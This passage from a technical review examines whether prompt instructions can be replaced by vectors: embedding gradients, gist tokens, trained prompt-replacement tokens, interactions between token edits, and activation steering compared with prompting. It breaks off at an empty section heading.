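A large shared component would produce this pattern. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, even though their second entries have opposite signs. If the first entry represents what most instructions share and the second represents what distinguishes empathy from disrespect, the cosine mostly measures the first. The shared part could simply be "rewrite this with a strong slant", which every phrase implies but "Edit RESPONSE" does not.

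Not every gradient can share this component, because some pairs in Llama 3 had cosines below −0.5. But the same few phrases recur in these negative pairs. Of the 30 pairs that Jones and colleagues tested in the editing task with GPT-4's expectations, 29 include "elegant" or "not preachy". In inference steering, all 30 include "elegant" or "coherent". "Elegant" points away from "cynical", "historical", "poetic" and "informative", which makes sense if those four share a large component and "elegant" has it reversed. Perhaps an elegant edit is close to what the model writes without any instruction. Its true gradient would then be near zero, and chance could determine which way the estimate points.

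For 25 phrases, Jones and colleagues also compared gradients of the same phrase on different questions and found them very similar. They take this as a sign that the vectors capture the phrase across contexts. But the gradients would also be similar if most phrases shared a common component. Comparing them with gradients of different phrases on different questions would test for this.

An easy test would be to subtract the average gradient over all phrases before computing the cosines. In the example, this removes the 10 from both vectors and leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. If the flagged pairs then held more often, the remainder would be the part worth using as a direction for "enthusiastic". If they held less often, most of the predictive power would come from the shared component.

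### A slope is not a step

TED's vectors predict some side effects of changing the whole prompt, but Jones and colleagues only compare the vectors. They never add one to the embedding to see whether the model becomes enthusiastic. The similarity between two vectors can predict behaviour even if adding either one would do nothing useful.

There are reasons to doubt that adding them would work well. A gradient describes the slope at the starting point:

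log P(o | e + δ) ≈ log P(o | e) + v · δ

This holds for a small change δ. Turning a neutral article into an enthusiastic one probably takes a large change, and the gradient may be quite different at that distance. The gradient also doesn't give the distance to move. Using it as a step requires choosing a geometry first, because the gradient, like the weights of a probe, is not a displacement.

The approximation also makes composition look easier than it is. If v · δ were exact, the effects of two changes on the log-probability would always add. Any interaction between them is in the second-order terms, which a gradient leaves out.

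Still, the experiment would take little compute. One could add the "enthusiastic" vector to the embedding of "Edit" at increasing strengths and compare the results with those from adding the word itself to the prompt. One could also take a small step, recompute the gradient at the new point, and repeat this thousands of times, which is how researchers train vectors to replace text.

### Gist tokens

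*Cartridges* (2025) classifies methods for compressing prompts into vectors by whether a model produces the vectors or gradient descent optimises them directly. Mu, Li and Goodman (2023) developed an early method of the first kind in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*. They added one new token to the vocabulary, the gist token, and placed it between an instruction such as "translate this to French" and the text to translate. During training, they blocked all positions after the gist token from attending to the instruction, so the model could follow the instruction only if the gist token carried its information.

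After its own weights were trained this way on about 130,000 examples with over 100,000 different instructions, the model could compress instructions it had never seen. A user runs a new instruction through the model once, stores what the model computed at the gist token, and uses that in place of the instruction in later prompts.

Mu and colleagues compared the outputs with those of a model given the full instruction, so a win rate of 50% means equal quality. With ChatGPT as the judge, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA reached 49.7% on new instructions similar to its training data and 45.8% on harder ones written by people, which averaged 26 tokens. Replacing each of the harder instructions with its most telling keyword gave a win rate of only 24.6%. FLAN-T5, which has a different architecture, did somewhat worse than LLaMA, with 46.2% and 42.5% on the two sets respectively.

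Compression can lose exact wording. When the instruction listed "Arts & Culture" as one of several categories, a compressed version produced "Culture". For the hand-written instructions, only about 10% of outputs were identical to the full model's.

A gist token takes up one position but holds much more than one vector. Its embedding is the same for every instruction. The instruction changes the vectors that later positions read through attention, two for each of LLaMA's 32 layers. Together they contain about 262,000 numbers, 64 times as many as a single token embedding. So the success of gist tokens doesn't show that changing one input embedding is enough to replace a phrase in the prompt.

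### One trained embedding for a long prompt

The best evidence that one input embedding can stand in for prompt text comes from *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs* (Dong, Jia and colleagues, 2025). A system prompt consists of the standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation. Dong and colleagues replace it with one trained vector, the Behavior-Equivalent Token, and leave the model's weights unchanged.

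Training a vector to store a long text is easier than training it to act like that text. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) reports that a Llama model with 1 billion parameters could reproduce 7,168 tokens from 16 trained vectors. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) notes that such a vector has to hold the full content of a text, not just a task instruction. But Dong and colleagues found that a vector trained only to reproduce a prompt does not work as a replacement for it. The same Llama model got 42% of school mathematics problems right without any system prompt and 2% with such a vector. The researchers think the vector contains both the prompt's content and an implicit command to recite it.

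Their solution is to move the command into a separate token. They first train a reconstruction token that makes the model repeat whatever text comes before it, and then freeze it. They need to do this only once per model. The Behavior-Equivalent Token, trained anew for each prompt, has two tasks:

- When the reconstruction token follows it, the model should reproduce the prompt.
- When a user's question follows it, the model should answer as it would with the full prompt. For this, the model first answers the question with the full prompt. Training then adjusts the vector until the model gives similar probabilities to each next token without the prompt.

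The quantity to minimise is a weighted sum of the errors on the two tasks:

L = (1 − λ) L_reconstruct + λ L_behaviour

with λ = 0.9, so most of the weight is on behaviour. Between 100 and 180 questions are enough, and nobody has to write model answers.

Dong and colleagues tested this on role-playing and school mathematics, using four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The role-playing prompts were about 337 tokens long, and the mathematics prompts, which included worked examples, were about 1,584 tokens long. On average, the trained token retained 98.9% of the full prompt's score.

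That figure overstates how well the token replaces the prompt, because the models already do fairly well without a prompt. Llama-3.1-8B won 60.4% of the role-playing comparisons with no system prompt, 69.3% with the full one and 66.2% with the token. The token therefore kept 95% of the full prompt's score but only 65% of its improvement. Across all eight combinations of model and task, the token kept an average of about 91% of the improvement, which is still a strong result for a single vector. In six of the eight, it kept 97% or more.

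Both tasks seem to be necessary. Without reconstruction, the same 8-billion-parameter model won 55.1% of the role-playing comparisons, fewer than with no prompt. Going from one vector to 16 often made role-playing worse for ordinary soft prompts, which are input vectors trained directly on correct answers.

Dong and colleagues' main compression figure, about 3,000 to 1, comes from a test on Harry Potter dialogue, where they compressed prompts by up to about 4,500 to 1. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the real text better. With two example dialogues in the prompt, perplexity was 26.1 for the full prompt and 20.3 for the token that replaced it. The token improved prediction, but a perfect stand-in would only match the prompt. The token probably encodes something from its training questions that the prompt doesn't contain.

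### Why the compressed prompts do not come apart

Suppose someone trains one token for "be concise and friendly" and another for "be friendly". Nothing in the training makes it likely that subtracting the second from the first would leave "be concise", as subtracting "man" from "king" was supposed to leave royalty. Training depends only on the model's output, and very different vectors can lead to the same output. Dong and colleagues cite earlier work in which many distinct vectors, in widely separated regions of the space, reproduced the same text. The difference between two trained tokens may therefore mostly reflect where each training run happened to end.

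That finding concerns vectors trained only for reconstruction, and training them to match the model's behaviour as well presumably narrows the range of vectors that would work. But word embeddings had another advantage, because a model learns them all together from texts in which "king" and "queen" appear in similar contexts, which makes regular offsets between them useful. Each Behavior-Equivalent Token is trained in a separate run on one prompt, and nothing in that training makes it represent "friendly" the same way as a token from another run.

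Adding two tokens at one position has a related problem, because their sum is a point that neither training run reached. The soft-thinking experiments suggest that the stronger token may determine the output. TED's vectors are better suited to arithmetic because they all describe changes to the same token from the same starting point. Unlike the trained tokens, they have not been shown to change any output.

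One could also place the two tokens side by side, like two sentences. But a token trained alone, directly before the user's question, may not work when another token comes before it. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) addresses this by putting 128 to 256 tokens of other text before the trained vectors in half of the training examples. The vectors then combine more reliably, even though each set is trained separately. So vectors that replace text may well be combinable, but apparently it helps to train them for it.

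## Why do edits to separate tokens fail to add up?

Vectors can be trained to work together, but the words of an ordinary prompt have not been trained this way. Suppose that shifting the embedding of "winter" makes a poem kinder, and shifting the embedding of "write" makes it more formal. Applying both shifts produces the sum of their effects only if each shift has the same effect whether or not the other is applied. This condition usually doesn't hold in a language model, because attention makes the processing of one position depend on the others.

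### The cross term

Let f be any score that one can compute from the output, such as the score of "kind" minus the score of "cruel". Let δ₁ and δ₂ be shifts to the embeddings e₁ and e₂ at two positions. A gradient like those of Jones and colleagues leaves out any interaction between the two shifts, so the expansion has to include the second-order terms:

f(e₁ + δ₁, e₂ + δ₂) ≈ f(e₁, e₂) + g₁ᵀδ₁ + g₂ᵀδ₂ + ½ δ₁ᵀH₁₁δ₁ + ½ δ₂ᵀH₂₂δ₂ + δ₁ᵀH₁₂δ₂

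Here g₁ and g₂ are the gradients at the two positions. The matrix H₁₁ describes how the gradient at the first position changes as the embedding there changes, and H₂₂ does the same for the second position. H₁₂ describes how the gradient at the first position changes as the embedding at the second position changes. If each embedding had a single entry, the last term would be a product of three numbers.

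The interaction between the two edits compares four runs of the model:

I = f(both) − f(first) − f(second) + f(neither)

In f(first), only the first shift is in place. Now substitute the expansion into each of the four. The starting value appears twice with a plus and twice with a minus, so it cancels. The terms with g₁ and H₁₁ appear in f(both) and f(first) and cancel too, as do those with g₂ and H₂₂. Only the last term appears in f(both) alone:

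I ≈ δ₁ᵀH₁₂δ₂

An edit can therefore have a strongly curved effect, for example one that levels off at high strength, without interacting with any other edit. We also can't predict how strongly two edits interact from their separate effects, even if we know those perfectly, because they contain no information about H₁₂. For embeddings with 4,096 entries, H₁₂ has about 17 million entries for every pair of positions. Checking a particular pair of edits doesn't require computing H₁₂, because four runs give I directly, and the definition of I is exact for steps of any size.

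### From "not good" to "very bad"

To see how large an interaction can be, take the following sentiment scores for four phrases. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | good | bad |
|---|---|---|
| not | −1 | +0.5 |
| very | +1 | −1 |

Start from "not good". Changing "not" to "very" raises the score from −1 to +1, a gain of 2. Changing "good" to "bad" raises it from −1 to +0.5, a gain of 1.5. Adding both gains to the starting score predicts −1 + 2 + 1.5 = +2.5 for "very bad", which would make it the most positive phrase of the four. Its actual score is −1, so the interaction is

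I = −1 − 1 − 0.5 + (−1) = −3.5

The same number measures how much the second edit changes the effect of the first. Changing "not" to "very" adds 2 next to "good" but subtracts 1.5 next to "bad", so changing "good" to "bad" shifts the effect of the first edit by −3.5.

Some interactions disappear when one measures scores instead of probabilities, but this one remains under any rescaling that keeps the phrases in the same order. "Very" still raises the score next to "good" and lowers it next to "bad", so the two changes can't be equal.

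### Perpendicular directions don't help

Edits can interact even when their directions represent unrelated meanings. Perpendicular directions limit the off-target effects of a single edit, but an edit to one token can still reduce the attention that another edited token receives.

Here is another invented example. Some position attends to three tokens, each with an attention score of 0. The softmax therefore gives each token a weight of 1/3. An edit to the first token raises its score to 2 and gives it a feature of size 1, say for kindness. Since e² is about 7.39, the token's weight, and so the amount of kindness that it contributes, becomes

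7.39 / (7.39 + 1 + 1) = 0.79

Now make the same kind of edit to the second token, for a formality feature perpendicular to kindness. Each of the two now contributes

7.39 / (7.39 + 7.39 + 1) = 0.47

Adding the separate effects predicts 0.79 of each feature, or 1.58 in total, which is impossible because the weights of all three tokens sum to 1. Each feature loses about 40% of its strength, even though neither direction contains any of the other. For kindness, the interaction is 0.47 − 0.79 − 0 + 0 = −0.32. The cross term alone would give −0.22. The two values differ because steps of this size are too large for a second-order approximation to be accurate.

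If the edits had added their features without changing the attention scores, each would have contributed 0.33, alone or together. But editing an embedding generally changes both the features and the attention scores. An attention score is roughly x₁ᵀWx₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the vectors at two positions and W is a learned matrix. Shifting these vectors by δ₁ and δ₂ adds a cross term, δ₁ᵀWδ₂, to the score even before the softmax. The angle between δ₁ and δ₂ doesn't determine the size of this term, because it also depends on W and can be large even when the shifts are perpendicular.

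### Words made of several tokens

These interactions matter most where meaning depends on a combination of tokens, which happens even within single words. In *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024) split the entries of a multilingual dictionary database into tokens for three families of open models. For most of the models, fewer than 1% of the entries were single tokens. This figure overstates the problem for ordinary English text, because the database covers many languages and includes rare words and set phrases. Still, a user who wants to shift "vegetarian" may find it split into "veg" and "etarian", and it isn't clear which token should move, or how far.

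The order of the pieces also matters. Gemma 2 splits "admit" into "ad" and "mit", and the same pieces in reverse order form "mitad", the Spanish word for "half". The two words have the same sum of token embeddings, as do "dog bites man" and "man bites dog".

Valois and colleagues therefore represent a word as a frame, an ordered list of linearly independent vectors, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. To compare a word A of k₁ tokens with a word B of k₂ tokens, they match the first token with the first, the second with the second and so on:

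ρ(A, B) = Σⱼ aⱼᵀ M bⱼ / √(k₁k₂)

The sum stops at the end of the shorter word, and M is the whitening matrix from Park and colleagues. A concept is the average frame of words that share a meaning, with one vector for each token position.

This keeps "admit" and "mitad" apart, but matching tokens by position can compare the wrong parts of words. If a model splits "unkind" into "un" and "kind", the formula compares the word "kind" with "un" instead of with the "kind" in "unkind". Over 99% of words had linearly independent token vectors, but this is weak evidence because a handful of vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions would nearly always be independent. Words also aligned with the average frames of their own concepts while random frames did not, but this is partly to be expected because each word contributes to the average.

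Valois and colleagues build their frames from output vectors and use them to choose between candidate next tokens, not to edit a prompt. An edit to the input would need one shift for each piece of a word, and those shifts could interact. Feucht and colleagues partly avoided this problem by working with the activation at a word's last token, where earlier layers may already have combined the pieces.

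Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, measured interactions between pairs of tokens in two older models, GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and BERT, which fills in gaps using the text on both sides. They removed one token, the other, or both, and combined the four outputs as in the formula for I. In BERT, surprisingly, pieces of the same word interacted less than other tokens did. They think this is because the model can predict a missing piece from the rest of the word. This gives little reason to expect the same from edits, which replace a piece instead of removing it. Changing "mit" to "apt" turns "admit" into "adapt" and leaves no gap for the model to fill.

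Idioms behave more as one would expect, given that the meaning of a phrase like "break a leg" doesn't follow from its words. In BERT, tokens within idioms interacted more than average pairs at every distance. In GPT-2, this was true only when the tokens were further apart and further from the word to be predicted.

### Which property belongs to whom

A prompt often describes several people or things, and the model has to keep track of which property belongs to which. For example, the prompt "Anna lives in Peru. Ben lives in Norway." would contain the same words if the two swapped countries, so the model needs some way to represent who lives where.

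Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models from the Pythia and LLaMA families do this with binding vectors. The model adds one vector to the activation at "Anna" and a matching vector at "Peru", and a different matching pair at "Ben" and "Norway":

activation at "Anna" ≈ content of "Anna" + b(1)
activation at "Peru" ≈ content of "Peru" + b′(1)

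When a question about Anna follows, the model retrieves the country whose binding vector matches hers. Points between two valid binding vectors, or beyond them on the same line, often work as binding vectors too, while random vectors do not. The model distinguishes two binding vectors less reliably when they are close together.

Binding is therefore additive at each position, but the reading step compares two positions. Feng and Steinhardt speculate that attention heads perform the comparison, since attention scores are products of vectors. Even a simple product creates an interaction. Suppose that each binding vector has a single entry, +1 or −1, and that the match between a person and a country is the product of their entries. Anna and Peru both have +1, so their match is 1. Flipping either entry alone changes the match to −1, an effect of −2. Adding the two effects predicts 1 − 2 − 2 =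 −3 for flipping both, but the true value is (−1) × (−1) = 1. The interaction is the difference, 4, which here equals the cross term exactly, since (−2) × 1 × (−2) = 4.

Someone who rewrites the prompt so that Anna lives in Norway and Ben in Peru makes a coordinated change without thinking about it, which an edit to one token can't do. Random vectors don't work as binding vectors, though, which is mildly encouraging because it suggests that binding uses a limited part of the space. A shift towards kindness that lies mostly outside that part may leave the pairings intact.

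*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examined nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. It reports that looking up an item by its position among the pairs works well near the beginning and end of the context but becomes unreliable in the middle. Models therefore combine this positional mechanism with a lexical one, which finds an item through the word it is paired with, and a reflexive one, which points to the item directly. So an edit to "Anna" might disturb the lexical mechanism but not the positional one, and the outcome could depend on where the sentence appears in the prompt.

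### Negation and its scope

Negation causes the same reversal in real models as in the "not good" example. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) discusses a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Removing "never" changes the sentiment score from positive to negative. Methods that attribute sentiment to individual words therefore mark both "never" and "fails" as positive. An editor who trusted those attributions might strengthen "fails" to make the review more favourable. The paper's method instead attributes the positive sentiment to the pair.

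*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a small model trained to add integers. A minus sign should have no effect until a number follows it, and most of the effect credited to the number comes from its interaction with the sign.

They also show that the choice of measure can hide this structure. In the function f = x₁ + x₁x₂², the second input has no effect when the first is 0, so its individual effect should be 0. Integrated Hessians, a measure built on second derivatives, still assign 4/9 of the interaction to the second input as an individual effect. The Möbius transform, which computes each group's effect minus the effects of all its smaller subsets, separates the individual effect from the interaction. For two inputs, it gives the I defined above if "neither" means that both are missing.

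Baniecki and colleagues also measure separately how each word in a pair affects the other's importance. In Gemma 3's response to a prompt about a chest scan, "pulmonary" gained importance when "embolism" was present, while removing "pulmonary" would have made "embolism" more important. They also checked whether their method finds word pairs that people had labelled as interacting, including negations. It found more of these as they counted more of its top-ranked pairs, but they describe this part of the work as a showcase of a few prompts.

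Negation is harder still because its scope can be ambiguous. "She didn't call because she was angry" can mean that anger kept her from calling, or that she called for some other reason. The effect of "not" on "call" depends on which reading the surrounding text supports. H₁₂ therefore changes when a third token changes, so an interaction measured in one sentence is only a rough guide to the interaction in another.

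### Measuring interactions in whole prompts

Examples show that interactions exist, but not how much of a model's behaviour they account for. To measure this, Kang and colleagues replaced random subsets of a text's words or sentences with a placeholder and ran the model on each version. For film reviews, f was a small classifier's score for positive sentiment. For questions about a text, f measured how likely Llama-3.2-3B was to give its original answer.

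With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets that one could mask, and just as many groups that might interact. SPEX assigns each group T a Fourier coefficient:

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ_S (−1)^|S∩T| f(S)

Here S is the set of masked inputs, and |S∩T| is the number of masked inputs in the group T. For a pair, the coefficient equals a quarter of the interaction I, averaged over all ways of masking the other inputs. Computing every coefficient for 100 words would take more than 10³⁰ runs. SPEX avoids this by assuming that only a few coefficients are large. It chooses the masks using an error-correcting code, which is designed to recover a message from a noisy signal, and can then find the large coefficients with 16,000 to 43,000 runs per text.

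To see how much the interactions contribute, Kang and colleagues compared predictions for 10,000 new random masks. They measured faithfulness as

R² = 1 − (squared prediction error) / (variance of the model's output)

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average. The table compares SPEX with the best additive fit, which gives each input one fixed effect. HotpotQA questions require combining several sentences, and DROP questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph.

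| Task | Inputs | Additive | With interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| DROP | 256–511 words | 0.44 | 0.48 |

The model always gives the same score for the same masked text, so any variation the best additive fit misses must come from interactions. Interactions account for about 16% of the variation in the shortest reviews, about 40% in the longest and about 60% in the shortest HotpotQA examples. SPEX recovers only part of this in long texts, explaining 12 of the roughly 40 percentage points in the longest reviews. Its perfect score on the shortest reviews is weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of runs there is comparable to the number of possible masks. The additive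 figure of 0.84 doesn't have this problem.

Pairwise interactions are enough for some tasks but not others. In the shortest reviews, adding all pairwise interactions to the additive fit raised faithfulness from 0.84 to 0.96. In the shortest HotpotQA examples, adding pairs raised it from 0.38 to only 0.63, while adding groups of three raised it to 0.77 and groups of four to 0.84. This makes sense for questions that need several facts at once. On such a task, a sum of edits corrected for every pairwise interaction could still be far off.

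A case study with GPT-4o mini found an interaction among a larger group of words. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem, a well-known moral dilemma, so that the trolley was moving away from the people on the track. They asked the model whether it was true that one should not pull the lever, and it wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. One of the strongest interactions behind this mistake was among four words, "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suspect that the model has overfitted to the original puzzle. If so, the words together trigger a familiar answer that none of them would trigger alone.

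### Cheaper methods and what they miss

SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for a text with 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same faithfulness with about a tenth as many, by using the fact that interactions are often hierarchical. If three words interact strongly, pairs among them usually do too, and the individual words tend to have effects of their own. In a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, dropping one member from a top-ranked group left another top-ranked group more than 80% of the time.

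Decision trees learn such patterns well because each branch adds a condition to the ones before it. Butler and colleagues therefore fit an ensemble of trees to the masked runs and computed the interactions from them. They tested this method on reviews and DROP paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA texts of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 words and image patches. On average, the results were about 15 to 25% more faithful than additive fits. For reviews and captioned images, around 200 coefficients were enough.

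In the binding example, someone editing a prompt would miss the interaction by taking the shortcut the hierarchy suggests, which is to test the words one at a time and then check pairs only among those that matter. Flipping Anna's entry lowers the match by 2 if Peru's is unchanged and raises it by 2 if Peru's has flipped, so the average effect of flipping Anna's is zero. Butler and colleagues confirm in simulations that trees do worse when large interactions come without smaller ones.

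ProxySPEX also discards small interactions, keeping only enough coefficients to cover 95% of their total squared size. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) introduces a method that computes interactions from the trees without this cutoff. Keeping more coefficients brings ProxySPEX closer to that method but takes much more computation. The small interactions may matter for a prompt with many edits, since many of them can add up.

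*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) relies on a proof that a set of interactions can reproduce a model's output for all 2ⁿ masked versions of a text. Any function of the masks can be described this way with enough interactions, so we learn little about language models from the proof alone. The more informative finding is that relatively few of the interactions are large.

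All of these experiments remove inputs, and a random mask removes about half of them at once. That is a much bigger change than moving the embedding of "winter" by 0.35 times its length, so the percentages probably overstate how strongly small edits would interact. None of these studies shifts embeddings along semantic directions, although the formula for I would work equally well for such shifts.

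### When token edits nearly add

Small steps help. Take the "not good" example and assume that the score changes smoothly between the four phrases:

f(s, t) = −1 + 2s + 1.5t − 3.5st

Here s is how far "not" has moved towards "very", and t is how far "good" has moved towards "bad". At s = t = 1, the interaction is as large as the two separate effects combined. At s = t = 0.1, the effects are 0.2 and 0.15 and the interaction is −0.035, a tenth of their sum. But edits this small barely move the score, from −1 to about −0.69, and fall far short of rewriting the phrase.

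One could instead spread a large edit over many tokens, each with a small shift. Suppose there are N tokens, that each shift has an effect of a/N, and that each pair has an interaction of c/N². The total effect is a, and the total interaction is

(N(N − 1)/2) × c/N² = c(N − 1)/(2N)

As N grows, this approaches c/2 instead of zero, because the number of pairs grows as fast as each interaction shrinks. Spreading the edit therefore works only if most pairs barely interact. This is plausible for many texts, because SPEX finds only a small number of large coefficients, but it is less certain for long texts, where SPEX fails to recover some interactions.

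Edited tokens compete less for attention when they receive only a small share of it. With 100 tokens instead of the three in the earlier example, an edited token contributes 0.069 alone and 0.066 alongside a second one, a loss of about 6% instead of 40%. But its contribution is much smaller even alone, so the edits again add up better but have less effect. Edits that change what a token contributes without changing its attention score would avoid this tradeoff, but there is no reason to expect a direction found from word meanings to leave the score unchanged.

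Edits to tokens that are further apart probably also add up better. Singhvi and colleagues found that in both GPT-2 and BERT, interactions between two tokens fell steadily as the tokens were further from each other and from the word to be predicted. They conclude that the models treat distant context much like a bag of words, in which order and grammar don't matter. Words closely linked by grammar also interacted more than others at the same distance in BERT, but this pattern was weaker in GPT-2. However, Singhvi and colleagues divide each interaction by the size of the whole output, whereas additivity requires the interaction to be small compared with the two tokens' separate effects. A distant pair could therefore score low because neither token has much influence.

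How well edits add up also depends on the property being changed. In short texts, an additive fit explained 84% of the variation in sentiment but only 38% in HotpotQA answers. Many words in a review give some evidence of its sentiment on their own, while a question that combines facts may have no answer until all of them are present. Additive edits are therefore better suited to changing a prompt's tone than to changing what it asks for, provided that the edited words aren't negated or part of an idiom.

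Checking whether a particular set of edits to a prompt adds up takes little compute. Ten edits form 45 pairs, so 56 runs (one with no edits, ten with a single edit and 45 with two) are enough to measure every separate effect and every pairwise interaction on that prompt. Testing groups of three or more edits would take more runs, but the HotpotQA results suggest that this is sometimes worthwhile.

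## How well does one direction added inside the model replace an instruction?

Edits to separate tokens interact because the layers have yet to combine those tokens. By the middle of a model, attention has had many chances to combine "not" and "good", so the activation at "good" can already represent a negative judgement. An edit there can counter that judgement directly, so one doesn't have to work out which words to change. An edit at the last layer is less useful because no layers remain to fit it to its context.

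Adding "be concise" before a request changes the activations at every position of the request. At one position and one layer, the change is

Δ = h(with the instruction) − h(without it)

Δ differs between requests and between positions. Steering replaces these different values of Δ with one vector, or a handful, so it works only as well as those vectors approximate them. Even adding the exact Δ at every position in a single layer wouldn't fully reproduce the instruction, because later layers would have no instruction tokens to attend to.

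### Subtracting one prompt from another

The cheapest way to estimate Δ uses two short prompts. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, call this activation addition. To make GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, more loving, they ran it once on "Love" and once on "Hate" and recorded the activations just before a chosen layer. When one prompt is shorter, they pad it with spaces so that the positions line up. They then subtract position by position:

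vᵢ = hᵢ("Love") − hᵢ("Hate")

Finally, they run the model on a new prompt, pause at the same layer, add αv₁ to the activation at the first position, αv₂ at the second and so on, and let the run continue. A two-token pair therefore changes only two positions, however long the new prompt is. With this change, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." They printed the most convincing of three completions for each example, so this is one of their better results.

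Adding a vector for weddings raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%. The vector had an effect at the first layer, worked best at the sixth and became weaker after that. It barely changed the model's accuracy on factual questions. With a love–hate vector, the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 continued 67% of negative film reviews positively, up from 42% without it. The continuations became less fluent, though, with their perplexity under another model rising from about 6 to 15.

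Some vectors failed. "Love" minus a blank prompt didn't make the model loving, perhaps because subtracting a blank prompt removes less of what any one-word prompt would contribute than subtracting "Hate" does. At a strength of 100, the wedding vector made the model's text badly ungrammatical. Turner and colleagues also tried to make the model follow the word "goose" with a particular scream, and got nonsense. That rule should apply only when "goose" appears, but a vector like this pushes in the same direction whether or not it does.

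### Is the vector just an extra word?

Adding the activations for "weddings" might have the same effect as inserting the word into the prompt. If so, activation addition would be an indirect form of prompting, and one could use token embeddings instead of intervening in the model's layers.

Turner and colleagues made completions angry by subtracting the layer 20 activations for "Calm" from those for "Anger" and adding the result back at layer 20. When they instead added the difference between the two token embeddings at layer 20, the completions became at most very slightly angrier. A difference taken just before layer 2 worked better, but some completions were insulting and others friendly. They conclude that the layers in between are mostly responsible for turning the word "anger" into something that makes the text angry.

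This test leaves open whether embedding edits work. Activations are much shorter in the early layers, so the embedding difference was a smaller edit, and they didn't rescale it to match. More importantly, they added it at layer 20, so it skipped the 20 layers that would normally process an embedding. When Kozlowski and colleagues shifted "winter" at the input, where every layer could process the edit, the model's answers changed.

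A second test compared adding the wedding vector with putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence. It measured perplexity relative to the unmodified model, so values below 1 mean better prediction.

| | Wedding vector | The word "weddings" |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences about weddings | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Other sentences | 0.994 | 1.132 |

The word and the vector both made sentences about weddings easier to predict. They are not equivalent, though, because the word made other sentences 13% harder to predict, while the vector left them almost unchanged. This is a weak test of whether a vector can replace an instruction, since a single word at the start of a sentence is a poor prompt and GPT-2-XL was not trained to follow instructions.

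The comparison with written instructions has the same problem, because OPT also had no instruction training. Prompting raised its toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.200, while steering lowered it to 0.112. The prompting figures also come from earlier work with different sampling settings. These results show only that steering can beat prompting on models that are bad at following prompts.

### Averaging over many pairs

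Contrastive activation addition averages over many prompts to reduce the effect of accidental differences, such as the spelling of "Love" and "Hate". *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that takes the mean activation at the last token of many prompts with a property and subtracts the mean for many prompts without it.

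The result is a single vector that can be added at many positions, whereas activation addition produces a short sequence of vectors tied to particular positions. Using a single vector removes the need to line up two prompts and makes it possible to keep steering the model throughout the answer. The drawback is that every position gets the same vector, including those where the instruction would have changed little. Both methods are now mostly baselines for newer ones.

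### Steering against simply asking

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting on the instruction-trained 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. It tested 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, at each of two layers per model. A method had to bring the concept into answers to ordinary requests that didn't mention it.

For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept, and the researchers put it before the request. For the steering methods, they built vectors from 144 example answers per concept, half with the concept and half without. They also tested sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large dictionary. A language model labels each feature from the texts where it is active, and steering adds the feature whose label matches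 the concept.

GPT-4o-mini gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for containing the concept, for addressing the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5 overall, and a 0 on any of the three ratings makes the overall score 0, so a method can't make up for ignoring the request by mentioning the bridge in every sentence.

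| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (training a small set of extra weights) | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (a vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

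Prompting scored almost four times as high on average as steering with difference in means, even though the setup favored steering. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, picked the best one on five requests and measured it on five others, while the prompt got a single attempt. The gap was wider in the larger model, which follows instructions better but is no easier to steer with difference in means.

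Bad directions don't seem to fully explain the poor steering. As a detector, the difference-in-means vector ranked a text with the concept above one without it about 94% of the time, slightly better than asking a language model to judge. Linear probes detected concepts equally well but steered even worse, with an average steering score of 0.098. For every method, increasing the steering strength always made the answers less relevant to the request.

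However, the examples may have put difference in means at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers with the concept, while Gemma wrote those without it, mostly in response to different requests. The average difference therefore also includes differences between the two models' writing, which could help detect the concept in similar data but be useless or harmful when added inside the model. Using pairs of answers by the same model to the same request would avoid this.

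### What later work changes

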